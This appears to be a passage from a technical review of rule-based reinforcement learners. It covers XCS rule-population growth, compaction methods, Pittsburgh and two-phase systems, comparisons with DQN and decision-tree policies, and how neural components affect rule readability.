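### More rules than table entries

Stein and colleagues trained XCS on a 16-by-16 picture of the video-game character Mario in seven colours. The system receives a position in the picture and chooses a colour, with a reward of 1,000 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A table with a reward for every pixel and colour needs 256 × 7 = 1,792 entries, and a table of only the correct colours needs 256. After 100,000 learning steps, XCS had an average of 2,760 distinct rules. Replaying stored experiences reduced this to about 2,150 at best, which is still more than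 the number of entries in the larger table. The comparison is a little unfair to XCS, because it receives positions as real numbers and has to discover the pixel boundaries. Even so, a person could see what the system had learned more easily from the picture than from the rules.

On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, where the task is to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, XCS ended with an average of 3,943 distinct rules. The data set has 699 cases, so that is more than five rules per case.

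The frozen lake gives a similar result. An eight-by-eight lake has 53 cells where the agent can stand and four possible moves in each, which makes 212 payoffs. In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, XCS needed between 521 and 616 distinct rules for this lake, depending on how slippery the ice was.

### Why there are so many

One reason is that rules overlap. In the Mario experiment, the average rule covered 0.92% of the picture, or about 2.4 pixels. If that average counts each distinct rule once, about 25 rules match any given point, or three or four for each colour. XCS averages their predictions, so a redundant rule that agrees with its neighbours hardly changes the estimate. Because the rule doesn't harm performance, the reward creates no pressure to remove it. Wider rules tend to displace narrower ones, but slowly, and the only firm limit on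 their number is the maximum population size that the engineer sets.

Engineers have good reason to set a high limit on the number of rules, because large populations often help training. A rule of thumb is to allow ten times as many rules as a good solution should need. When Heider and colleagues used an automatic search to set the limit for XCSF, the resulting limits were much larger, and the final populations were at or near the maximum.

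Many of the rules in a trained population are also new. The genetic algorithm keeps producing new rules until training stops, so the last ones have had little testing. In Heider and colleagues' runs, XCSF seemed to be stuck in a cycle of creating rules by covering and soon deleting them to make room. Most rules dated from late in training, long after the error had stopped changing meaningfully, and about 10% of the final population had never been updated. XCSF can normally absorb a new rule into a wider parent that already covers it, but the rapid turnover seems to have made this useless.

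The number of inputs matters too. A box that spans a fifth of the range of each input covers 4% of the space when there are two inputs, but only about one ten-millionth when there are ten. The rules Stein and colleagues found for the cancer data, which has ten inputs, also had about that volume on average. Boxes fit some problems poorly even with two inputs. In *Function Approximation with XCS*, Butz, Lanzi and Wilson trained XCSF to approximate a wave that runs diagonally across the input space. Rectangular conditions fitted it badly, and the population of rules did not shrink during training.

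### Removing rules after training

Compaction removes redundant or poor rules once training is over. The simplest method is to delete every rule with too few updates, but this can leave some situations without any rule. Bishop and Gallagher designed Greedy Niche Mass Compaction, or GNMC, to prevent such gaps. It gives each rule a "mass", for which they mainly used fitness, and a setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 determines how much mass to remove. The procedure is:

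1. For every state and action, collect the action set.
2. Sort these rules by mass, largest first, and add up the total.
3. Go down the list, marking rules to keep, until their combined mass reaches at least $(1-\rho)$ of the total.
4. After going through all states and actions, delete every rule that has no mark.

Since $\rho$ is always less than 1, GNMC marks at least one rule in every action set. A rule needs only one mark to survive, and it then stays in every action set it belongs to.

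Suppose an action set has four rules with fitnesses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which predict payoffs of 10, 12, 20 and 4. The fitnesses add up to 1, so the system's estimate is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 12 + 0.15 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 4 = 11.8.$$

An engineer who wants to remove 30% of the mass sets $\rho$ to 0.3, so the rules GNMC keeps must have a combined mass of at least 0.7. The fittest rule contributes 0.5, which isn't enough, and the next one brings the total to 0.8. GNMC stops there. If no other action set needs the remaining two rules, they disappear and the estimate becomes

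$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 12}{0.8} = 10.75.$$

The rule that predicted 20 had been pulling the estimate up. Suppose another action has an estimate of 11. A greedy system with all four rules would choose the first action, but after compaction it would choose the other one. The two remaining rules therefore describe the compacted system exactly, but not the original. If the engineer keeps running the original and uses the short version only for reading, the short version is a post-hoc explanation, and such explanations may not match the system they are meant to explain. Running the compacted system avoids that problem, but the engineer then has to test it again.

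Bishop and Gallagher tested GNMC on 30 trained XCSF populations for each of two versions of the eight-by-eight lake. They measured value error, the average gap between the estimated and correct payoffs, and policy accuracy, the share of cells in which the system picks a best action. With fitness as the mass, compaction greatly reduced the number of distinct rules. At the strongest setting, a $\rho$ of 0.99, GNMC keeps roughly one rule per action set, or at most about 212 rules on this lake. In the version without slipping, value error fell very slightly and policy accuracy stayed the same.

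On the slippery lake, compaction at the strongest setting lowered policy accuracy slightly, from an average of 83.2% across runs to 81.2%, a loss of about one cell in 53. When Bishop and Gallagher kept the least fit rules instead, accuracy fell to 61.7%, so fitness is a good guide to which rules matter.

Individual systems changed more than the averages suggest. Bishop and Gallagher gave each one 150 attempts to reach the goal 100 times from the top-left corner. All 30 succeeded before compaction, but two failed afterwards. The average number of steps to the goal rose from 15.4 to 32.8 in one of the other runs and fell from 32.9 to 15.3 in another. Large drops in performance often came from a few cells at the edge of the lake where the agent now tried to walk off the grid and could move forward only by slipping. Compaction can therefore improve or worsen a system's behaviour.

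GNMC also has to go through every state, which is easy on a lake with 53 cells and impossible with continuous sensors. Butz and colleagues avoided this by changing how rules match. Their method starts with the experienced rule that has the lowest error, deletes all other rules that match the centre of its region, and adds their copy counts to its own. It then repeats this with the next-best remaining rule. To prevent gaps, the system uses the rules closest to an input, whether or not the input lies inside their regions, and takes as many as it needs to reach a total of 20 copies.

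On three wave-shaped functions of two inputs, this cut the number of rules by more than 90% on average, from 2,344 to 251, from 2,011 to 71 and from 2,106 to 101. The errors rose from 0.0039 to 0.0056, from 0.0018 to 0.0022 and from 0.0026 to 0.0030, but stayed well below the tolerance of 0.01.

Compaction leaves fewer rules but makes each one harder to understand. A rule's original condition showed where it applied, regardless of the other rules. After compaction, a rule applies wherever it is among the closest, so the reader needs to know its neighbours and their copy counts as well. The regions in these experiments were also rotated ellipsoids, which are harder to picture than boxes when there are many inputs. A set of 71 such rules is clearly better than a set of 2,011, but less readable than 71 ordinary if-then rules.

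Both methods also assume that the main learning is over. If an adaptive system resumes normal learning, covering and the genetic algorithm will refill the population, and any explanation based on the compacted rules will go out of date.

### Evolving the whole rule set

XCS is a Michigan-style system, which evolves individual rules and treats the whole population as the solution. A Pittsburgh-style system evolves a population of complete rule sets and scores each set as a whole. The engineer can then discourage redundant rules by fixing the size of a set in advance or by giving larger sets lower scores.

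PPL-ST, which *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* introduced, uses a fixed size. Each rule set has 7, 21 or 42 rules, depending on the size of the lake. A rule has a box as its condition, an action and a linear payoff prediction, and it also tracks the variance of the payoff around that prediction. Its strength is

$$\text{strength} = \text{prediction} - \sqrt{\text{variance}},$$

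and the system takes the action of the strongest matching rule. A rule that predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.0025 has a strength of 0.45, so it beats a rule that predicts 0.6 with a variance of 0.04, whose strength is 0.4. This makes a single decision easier to explain than in XCS, because one rule determines the action and there is no average to work out.

The paper compared PPL-ST with an XCS whose rules made linear predictions, on lakes of three sizes with four levels of slipperiness. XCS stores payoffs for bad actions as well as good ones, so comparing total rule counts would favour PPL-ST. The last two columns of the table therefore count only the rules that advocate the system's chosen action in some cell. The ranges cover the four levels of slipperiness.

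| Lake | Payoffs in a full table | XCS, all rules | XCS, rules for chosen actions | PPL-ST, rules for chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 44 | 144–203 | 64–108 | 6–7 |
| 8 × 8 | 212 | 521–616 | 236–321 | 17–18 |
| 12 × 12 | 456 | 1,124–1,459 | 527–790 | 33–35 |

A person could read 18 rules about a 53-cell lake in a few minutes, and those rules are a summary. But XCS uses more rules for its chosen actions than the lake has cells.

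The smaller rule sets didn't consistently perform worse. PPL-ST earned significantly more reward than XCS on six of the twelve lakes, about the same on two and less on four. It did better at all three sizes when the ice was most slippery, but worse on the largest lake at the two intermediate levels of slipperiness.

The main drawback of PPL-ST is the computation it needs, because it scores each rule set by running many complete episodes. On the largest slippery lakes, it evaluated 672 rule sets in each of 250 generations, with 3,430 episodes per evaluation. That comes to about 576 million episodes, several orders of magnitude more than XCS needed. At one second per episode, they would take 18 years on a single processor, although the work is easy to divide among many. A controller can't learn this way at a real intersection, so the method needs a fast and accurate simulator.

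### Finding rules first and choosing among them later

A Pittsburgh-style system changes several rules at once but scores only the whole set, so it may discard an improvement to one rule because another got worse. SupRB, which Heider and colleagues compared with XCSF, alternates between two separate phases, finding rules and choosing among them. A genetic algorithm chooses the rules, using a score that rewards low error and a small number of rules. In these experiments, the pool of candidate rules reached 128.

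The motivation came partly from potential users at a manufacturing company, whose requirements Heider (2025) collected in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*. They wanted explainable models, and rule-based learning seemed like a good fit, but the major existing learning classifier systems couldn't produce the kind of models they described.

The table shows averages over 64 runs on each data set. A model that always predicted the mean would have an error of about 1. The XCSF figures exclude rules that had never been updated.

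| Data set | SupRB rules | XCSF rules | SupRB error | XCSF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2.7 | 2,253 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Aerofoil noise | 26.4 | 962 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| Concrete strength | 22.3 | 563 | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Cooling of buildings | 12.8 | 1,029 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

SupRB used between 25 and 850 times fewer rules than XCSF. XCSF was significantly more accurate on the power plant and aerofoil data, SupRB was significantly more accurate on the cooling data, and the difference on the concrete data was not significant. A combined analysis gave a 63% probability that XCSF is the more accurate system and a 28% probability that SupRB is. SupRB's error was 65% higher on the aerofoil data, but on the power plant data XCSF's 2,250 extra rules improved accuracy very little. Heider and colleagues acknowledge that stronger compaction would probably have narrowed the gap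 in the number of rules, but most compaction methods are for classification and would need adapting.

Even a small rule set can take some time to read. The concrete data has eight inputs, so each SupRB rule has 25 numbers: 16 interval limits, eight coefficients and a constant. Heider and colleagues print one rule from a model that has 23 rules and so 575 numbers. An engineer who knows concrete can still learn from the printed rule, for instance that within its range more cement raises the predicted strength and more water lowers it. An XCSF model with 563 rules of the same form has about 14,000 numbers.

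HEROS, a more recent system for classification, also separates the two tasks. *Phase-Alternation and Tree-Initialization to Facilitate Interpretable Rule-based Machine Learning* (Lipschutz-Villa, Bandhey and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule search that resembles XCS, with up to 2,000 rules and 200,000 learning steps by default. A second search then combines these rules into sets, improving 100 candidate sets over 200 rounds. SupRB needs a setting for how much accuracy to give up for a shorter rule set. HEROS instead looks for sets that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and size. It offers the user several of these, so someone who can cope with only ten rules can see how much accuracy they would lose.

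The original HEROS ran the rule search once and then the set search, so users had to decide in advance how long to look for rules. The 2026 version can alternate between the two searches and can take its first rules from decision trees, so the early rounds have useful rules to combine. Users can stop when satisfied or continue training later.

Lipschutz-Villa and colleagues say that the original HEROS largely matched or beat ExSTraCS, an established descendant of XCS for labelled data, with far smaller rule sets. In their survey, Schönberner and colleagues report more mixed results. HEROS did better on noisy data, in some cases with only 10% of the population size, but ExSTraCS did better on three of five multiplexer tasks, artificial puzzles where some input bits determine which other bit is the answer. HEROS seems strongest on noisy data, where a large population can easily fill up with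 rules that fit the noise.

Schönberner and colleagues list large populations as an unsolved problem and consider two-phase systems promising but not yet fully established. SupRB and HEROS learn from a fixed set of examples with known answers, whereas a traffic controller receives only the payoff of the plan it chose and has to learn while traffic conditions change. PPL-ST does learn from rewards, but it needs a simulator. So far, the systems with the most readable rule sets lack XCS's ability to learn while running.

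## How much performance do rule-based learners give up?

XCS can learn while it runs, but it often learns badly in tasks with long sequences of actions. A 2020 comparison of XCS with DQN suggests that when rules perform worse than a neural network, the main cause is how they were trained rather than the form of the model. In that case, good rules exist that the learner failed to find, and researchers may be able to fix this. If the form were the cause, no readable set of rules would do well, and an engineer would have to choose between performance and readability.

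### XCS and DQN on three control tasks

Stein and colleagues ran XCS, XCS with experience replay and a plain DQN 30 times each on three tasks. In the chain task, the agent moves along 16 positions and has to keep going forward to reach the large reward at the end. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. A run counted as failed if its mean return, the total reward per episode, was below the task's threshold.

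| Task | Failed runs: XCS | Failed runs: XCS with replay | Failed runs: DQN | Mean return: XCS | Mean return: XCS with replay | Mean return: DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 9 | 0 | 138.6 | 95.3 | 143.1 |
| CartPole | 7 | 9 | 0 | 110.6 | 93.0 | 122.2 |
| MountainCar | 29 | 29 | 3 | 29.2 | 38.6 | 505.0 |

DQN's lead over XCS in mean return was statistically significant only on MountainCar, and a change to that task probably increased it. The standard version deducts 1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Stein and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching the top and nothing otherwise, so the learner had no information until it first got there by chance. They also extended the episodes from 200 to 500 steps because both versions of XCS had trouble reaching the top. DQN's mean return of 505 means it reached the top in about half of its episodes, compared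 with about 3% for XCS.

On CartPole the averages are fairly close, but 7 of the 30 XCS runs failed. For an engineer who trains a single controller, that failure rate matters at least as much as the average.

On the Mario picture, replaying four experiences per step raised the share of correct colours from 88% to 94%, and replaying eight raised it to 96%. On the chain, however, replay reduced the mean return by 31%.

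### How overgeneral rules take over

Stein and colleagues attribute the failures to uneven sampling. The agent visits some situations far more often than others, and XCS can estimate a rule's accuracy only from the situations where the rule has been active. A rule that is badly wrong in a rare situation can therefore look accurate.

The chain experiment set both the learning rate and the error tolerance to 0.1. To illustrate with these settings and invented payoffs, suppose a rule for "move forward" covers a common situation with a payoff of 1 and a rare one with a payoff of 6. The rule has settled on a prediction of 1, with an error estimate of 0.

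1. The agent meets the rare situation once. The rule's error estimate rises to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and its prediction to 1.5. The error is now five times the tolerance, so the rule's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.00003.
2. The agent goes back to the common situation. After $k$ more updates there, the error estimate is $0.5 \times 0.9^k (1 + k/9)$. At the 29th update it falls below 0.1.
3. XCS now treats the rule as fully accurate again. The rule predicts 1.02, which is still wrong by almost 5 in the rare situation.
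4. Because the rule is wide, it breeds often, and its offspring displace narrower rules that had the rare situation right.

If the rare situation comes up once in every 100 updates, XCS treats the rule as fully accurate for about 70 of them. If both situations came up equally often, the error estimate would stay near 2.5 and the accuracy near one hundred-millionth, so the rule would hardly ever reproduce. The rule is equally wrong at either frequency, but XCS can detect this only when visits to the two situations are balanced.

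Sparse rewards make this problem worse. Until the car in MountainCar first reaches the top, every payoff is 0, so a rule that covers the whole valley and predicts 0 has no error. Such rules may fill the population before the first reward arrives. In a long chain of actions, the rare situations are often the ones near the goal, and if XCS underestimates their payoffs, it also underestimates the payoffs of all the moves that lead there. Stein and colleagues add that mutation tends to make strings of 0, 1 and # more specific, a safeguard that the intervals in box conditions lack.

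Replay breaks up the order of experiences but draws them at random from the same uneven collection, so rare situations stay rare. With four replayed experiences per step, a rule completes its 29 forgiving updates in far fewer moves, and the genetic algorithm has more chances to copy it. The chain results fit this account. With replay, the average rule's share of the input space rose from 7% to 13%, and the number of distinct rules fell from 153 to 93. This smaller population would be judged more readable by rule count, but it performed worse.

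To test the explanation, Stein and colleagues started each episode in a random situation, a technique that Pier Luca Lanzi had proposed for XCS in 1999. Neither version of XCS then failed on the chain or on MountainCar. On the chain, XCS had a mean return of 149.2, compared with 148.0 for DQN. On MountainCar, the average rule in XCS with replay covered 1% of the input space instead of 5%, and the number of rules rose from 383 to 1,150. XCS can therefore find good rule-based policies for both tasks under favourable conditions.

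Besides balancing the visits, random starts put the car close to the top of the hill in some episodes, so it finds the reward much sooner. The experiment can't separate these two effects. DQN benefited from random starts as well. In CartPole, random starts made the task harder because the controller had to rescue poles that were already falling. All 30 runs of all three systems failed, though DQN's mean return (38.8) was well above that of XCS (13.8). Random starts are also difficult to arrange outside a simulator, since an engineer can't choose the traffic conditions in which a traffic controller starts. Stein and colleagues concluded that they did not yet fully understand why DQN did so much better on difficult sequential tasks.

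### Newer results with XCS

XCS still has this weakness, or a similar one. In their survey, Schönberner and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Marco Steinberger and colleagues tested XCS on 51 problems from five established reinforcement learning benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and performed well despite noise, but it failed completely on two of the benchmarks.

Some newer work suggests replay may be less harmful. Schönberner and Tomforde added DQN's fixed targets to XCSF, and combining them with replay seemed to make training more stable and improve results. Double Q-learning, another technique used with neural networks, reduces overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates, but it made XCSF perform worse when they used it without fixed targets.

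Other rule-based learners have progressed slowly compared with deep reinforcement learning. Anticipatory classifier systems, whose rules also predict the next situation, first solved CartPole in 2025, when Romain Orhand and Ali Ayadi removed a bias from the learning process and divided the continuous readings into ranges. Stein and colleagues' plain DQN had solved it in all 30 runs five years earlier.

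XCS compares better with simpler learners. Hansmeier (2023), in *XCS for Self-awareness in Autonomous Computing Systems*, used it to set a processor's clock frequency so that programs would run at a target speed. XCS consistently did better than Q-learning with a table, although a table with ten bins came very close on one program. XCS learned very differently than it does on the usual artificial problems, and features of the task could keep it from finding the best solution. Hansmeier wants XCS to detect such features and adjust its settings automatically. The comparison makes a reasonable case for XCS over a table, but a neural network would be harder to beat.

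### Trees trained on the task itself

Decision trees are another test of how well a readable policy can perform. Researchers often build a tree to imitate a trained network. Of the 27 works on tree policies that Saulières lists, 17 do this and 10 learn the tree directly.

Direct training is hard because a tree gives gradient descent nothing to follow. A small change to a threshold usually changes no decisions at all, and when it does change one, the jump is abrupt. SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, therefore searches for the tree instead. It works as follows:

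1. Start with a random policy and compute $V_{\text{old}}(s)$, the discounted reward this policy can expect from each state $s$.
2. Keep these values fixed and search for the tree $\pi$ that maximises
$$\sum_{s} \Phi(s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \left[ R(s, \pi(s), s') + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s') \right].$$
3. Compute the values of the new tree, use them as $V_{\text{old}}$, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree found.

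The bracket has the same form as the Q-learning target. $\Phi(s)$ weights each state by its importance, and Xiong and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments. With the old values fixed, a state's contribution depends only on the action the tree assigns to it, so the program can evaluate the states separately.

The search in the second step divides the possible trees into groups. For each group, it calculates an upper bound on the trees' scores by using the best tree in the group for each state separately. If this bound is lower than the score of the best tree found so far, the search can discard the whole group. OMDT, an earlier method by Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer, optimises the tree and the values together, which makes all the states depend on one another and becomes slow on large problems.

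Xiong and colleagues gave both methods an hour on each of nine problems and limited trees to eight leaves. One version of SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The scores are normalised returns, and higher is better.

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT started from OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
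| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| CSMA 2-4 | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| WLAN 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| WLAN 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Xiong and colleagues write that the version with a head start consistently outperforms OMDT, but it scored lower on three of the nine problems. Its reported gain of 506% on CSMA 2-2, a network protocol, is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. The gain on FireWire is substantial. On the tiger problem, the head start produced a much worse tree than a random start, so the search can evidently get stuck. Xiong and colleagues guarantee that SPOT reaches the best policy only if a tree of the permitted size can represent it.

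This comparison doesn't include a neural network, so the scores can't show how much performance is lost by using a small tree. SPOT also requires a complete list of states and advance knowledge of $T$ and $R$, so it suits planning for a well-understood problem better than adaptive learning.

The tiger problem shows that small trees have difficulty comparing two inputs. A tiger chases an antelope on a five-by-five grid, and an eight-leaf tree covers all 625 combinations of their positions. Xiong and colleagues describe the tiger as moving up when it is below its prey, but the tree only tests whether the tiger's height is at most 0.4, so the tiger can move up while the antelope is beneath it. An ordinary tree compares one input with a fixed number at each test, so it needs many tests to find out which animal is higher.

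### A bridge policy with one test

An oblique tree can make that comparison in one test, because it tests a weighted sum of inputs, such as the tiger's height minus the antelope's. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) trained oblique trees to plan the upkeep of steel bridge girders. The inputs are the shares of the girders in each of four conditions, from $s_1$ (best) to $s_4$ (worst). Each year the policy chooses among doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, at prices from 0 to 2,000 units. The aim is to minimise the discounted cost of this work plus the risk of failure over 200 years.

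Like Silva and colleagues, Moayyedi and Yang softened the tests so that gradient descent could adjust them. A soft test sends the input down one branch with probability

$$\sigma(z; T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}},$$

where $z$ is the weighted sum plus a constant and $T$ is here a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, a $z$ of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%. At 0.01 the same $z$ makes the branch practically certain. Training begins at 1, where the gradients are useful, and gradually cools to 0.01, where the soft tree acts almost exactly like an ordinary one. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. After training, the program makes every test a plain yes-or-no question and removes tests without meaningful weights, branches that no input can reach, and tests whose two outcomes are the same.

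The tree started with 1,023 tests and ended with one:

$$\text{repair if } 5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 \le 3.88, \text{ otherwise do maintenance.}$$

Over 1,000 simulated episodes, this rule cost an average of 1,594 units, 3.5% more than a neural network's average of 1,541. Costs varied so much between episodes that the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, if the two sets of episodes were independent. In another 1,000 episodes, the rule cost less than two other readable policies. It cost 10% less than one based on structural reliability and 25% less than one based on the most common condition of the girders.

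Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the soft tree's average cost from 1,577 to 3,754 units, while making it ten times weaker changed little. An engineer who insists on simplicity too early in training can therefore lose far more performance than the final pruning does.

Even this formula is easy to misread. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best. In their sample of 222 Oregon bridges, the average shares are 63.5% and 33.3%, but the left-hand side then comes to 3.41, so the decision under the rule is repair. Because the four shares add up to 1, the second term has little effect, and the rule is nearly the same as "repair if less than about 70% of the girders are in the best condition", which is easier to apply than the formula but takes some algebra to derive.

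The result comes from a simulator with assumed prices and repair effects, and Moayyedi and Yang warn against using the policy on real bridges until bridge owners have checked those assumptions. The bridge problem also has a good solution that is very simple. The same paper includes a classification test with a less simple solution, using data with two inputs and four classes with curved boundaries. An ordinary tree classified 57% of the test cases correctly and an oblique tree 60%, compared with 98% for a small network.

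Moayyedi and Yang present this gap as the performance given up for interpretability, but part of it is due to the trees' size and training. Both trees were limited to 15 tests. An oblique tree with up to 63 tests, trained by the cooling method, got 92% right. That is close to the network's accuracy, but a tree with 63 weighted sums is hard to read.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

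Rudin expected this to happen often because a dataset rarely has one clearly best model. Many different models may fit almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be readable. She also argued that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find its mistakes and improve it. She acknowledged that finding the readable model can be hard. Xiong and colleagues note that she named optimising small logical models, such as decision trees, as the field's main challenge.

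The bridge policy is a good example of Rudin's argument. The network and the one-test rule perform almost equally well, which nobody could have told from the network's 4,745 parameters. The MountainCar results also fit her argument, since XCS failed on a task for which good rules existed.

There is also some evidence that people can improve a readable policy. Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement, as a bridge agency might, to rehabilitate the girders when more than 10% are in the worst condition. The average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561 units, though a difference this small could be chance. Hansmeier's evidence is stronger. When he gave XCS handwritten rules that forbid unsafe actions, it found solutions faster and with fewer rules than when a separate safety program blocked the same actions.

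The main objection to Rudin's argument is that it depends on meaningful inputs, and she made it mainly about such data. For example, the share of girders in good condition already summarises a great deal of inspection work, so a threshold on it makes sense. Moayyedi and Yang's classification test suggests that the argument also requires that a few simple tests on the available inputs can separate the situations that need different actions. In their test, which had only two inputs, a network beat a small tree by almost 40 percentage points because the boundaries between the classes didn't follow simple lines.

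Rule-based learners usually can't match neural networks on raw images. DQN's original input for Atari games was four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A box condition with a lower and an upper limit for each number would have 56,448 limits, and the brightness of any single pixel is little help in locating a ball. If the ball moves a few pixels to the side, different inputs change and the rule no longer matches. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can recognise the ball wherever it is.

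Studies in Schönberner and colleagues' survey are consistent with this. Simple classifier systems solved various visual puzzles from patches of 3×3 to 5×5 cells, but failed to scale to larger patches. A newer rule learner for data with 2,048 features outperformed other readable methods and rivalled some opaque ones, but large deep-learning models outperformed it.

Schönberner, Mackensen and Tomforde made XCSF work on greyscale images by shrinking them or by using a network to compress each one into a short list of numbers. Shrinking was simple and effective, while compression left fewer inputs. They expect compression to work better in complex environments, where a small image loses too much detail. But readers can't tell what the compressed numbers represent, so the rules become harder to interpret. Moayyedi and Yang note that trees have the same problem when network layers process the inputs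 first, because a separate method is then needed to explain what the tree is testing.

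## What happens to a rule when a neural network computes part of it?

Since 2002, researchers have put neural networks inside rules, hoping to keep the rule population while getting closer to a network's performance. A network can replace a rule's payoff prediction, its condition, or both its condition and its action. Which part it replaces determines how much of the rule a person can still read.

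### The parts of a prediction

Schönberner and colleagues describe most evolutionary rule-based learners with one formula:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(x)\,\gamma_k\,\hat f_k(x).$$

The sum runs over all $K$ rules. The match $m_k(x)$ is 1 if rule $k$ applies to the input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The local model $\hat f_k(x)$ is the rule's own prediction, and the mixing weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much that prediction counts. The weights of the matching rules add up to 1.

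XCS computes this sum once for each action, using only the rules that advocate that action. Each rule's mixing weight is its share of those rules' total fitness. In the earlier example, the two rules for A-12 therefore have mixing weights of 0.658 and 0.342.

The table orders the main designs roughly by how much of a rule becomes opaque. None of them uses a network to compute the mixing weight, so an engineer can look up the fitness and error estimate of even the least readable rule.

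| Kind of rule | Where it applies | What it does | Why it expects that payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, constant payoff | Readable limits | Stated action | Average of past payoffs |
| Box, linear payoff | Readable limits | Stated action | One coefficient per input |
| Box, neural payoff | Readable limits | Stated action | Only by trying inputs |
| Neural condition, linear payoff | Only by trying inputs | Stated action | One coefficient per input |
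| One network for condition and action, constant payoff | Only by trying inputs | Only by trying inputs | Average of past payoffs |
| Box over compressed inputs, linear payoff | Limits on quantities with no clear meaning | Stated action | Coefficients on the same quantities |

### A network for the payoff

Unlike a constant payoff, XCSF's linear payoff shows which inputs raise or lower the payoff inside the box. It uses nine parameters for eight inputs. A reader can also use it to work out the lowest and highest payoffs the rule can predict. For example, a rule with one input, a constant of 10, a coefficient of 20 and a box from 0.2 to 0.6 always predicts a payoff between 14 and 22. With more inputs, the reader finds the lowest payoff by choosing the end of each interval that gives the smaller product of coefficient and input, then adding those products to the constant. Choosing the larger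 products gives the highest payoff.

In 2006 Pier Luca Lanzi and Daniele Loiacono replaced the linear model with a small neural network. *X-KAN* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) gives the number of parameters in a network with $n$ inputs, one hidden layer of $H$ units and one output as $H(n+2)+1$. A network with eight inputs and 32 hidden units therefore has 321 parameters. Each hidden unit has eight input weights, a bias and an output weight, which makes 320, and the output has its own bias.

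If the condition is still a box, a reader can see where such a rule applies and which action it specifies. Training the network can change many estimates at once, but the spillover described earlier stays within the box, whose boundaries a reader can look up. It is much harder to tell why the rule predicts a particular payoff. An engineer can vary one input and watch the prediction, but the result may be different when the other inputs have other values. There is also no longer a quick way to find the prediction's exact upper and lower limits.

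Shiraishi and colleagues' system, X-KAN, uses Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) as local models. A KAN learns a separate curve for each connection, whereas an ordinary network applies a fixed nonlinear function at each unit. X-KAN had a lower test error than XCSF on all eight function-approximation problems. Both systems were limited to 50 rules and then compacted, which left X-KAN with 7.2 rules on average and XCSF with 6.2.

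X-KAN and XCSF use similar numbers of rules, but X-KAN's rules are harder to read because each contains a much larger model. On the concrete data, which has eight inputs, each local model has 1,395 parameters in X-KAN and nine in XCSF. X-KAN's mean absolute error was 0.078, compared with 0.191 for XCSF, with the target values scaled to run from −1 to 1. A person could plot a KAN's curves, but each of these rules has 153 of them, and 17 take sums of other curves as their input. Shiraishi and colleagues hope to extract readable formulas from the local networks, but leave this to future work.

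### A network for the condition

Preen, Wilson and Bull (2019), in *Autoencoding with a Classifier System*, gave every rule two separate networks, one for the condition and one for the prediction. A rule matches when its condition network's output is above 0.5. They used these rules to compress and rebuild images, but the same kind of condition also works for rules that predict payoffs.

A program can easily check whether such a rule applies to a particular input by running the network. Finding all the inputs it applies to requires testing every possible input. An engineer could do this for the 53 cells of the frozen lake and draw a map for each rule. With a dozen continuous sensors, sampling is the only practical option, and it can miss small regions where the rule applies. Preen and colleagues measured how general a rule was by the share of inputs it matched.

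Size alone doesn't explain the difference. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the condition networks in one experiment ended up with about two hidden units and 1,650 weights. A box would have almost as many numbers, with 1,568 limits. But each limit concerns one pixel, and an input that breaks it is excluded whatever the other pixels are. In a network, one bright pixel can compensate for a dark one elsewhere, so no single weight decides whether an input is in or out.

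An engineer also can no longer tell in advance, from reading the rule, which states an update can affect. In Preen and colleagues' system, gradient descent adjusts only the prediction network, so a rule's region stays the same for as long as the rule exists. Some earlier systems used one network both to decide where a rule applies and to make its prediction. If gradient descent changes hidden units that both tasks share, correcting a prediction can also move the rule's border.

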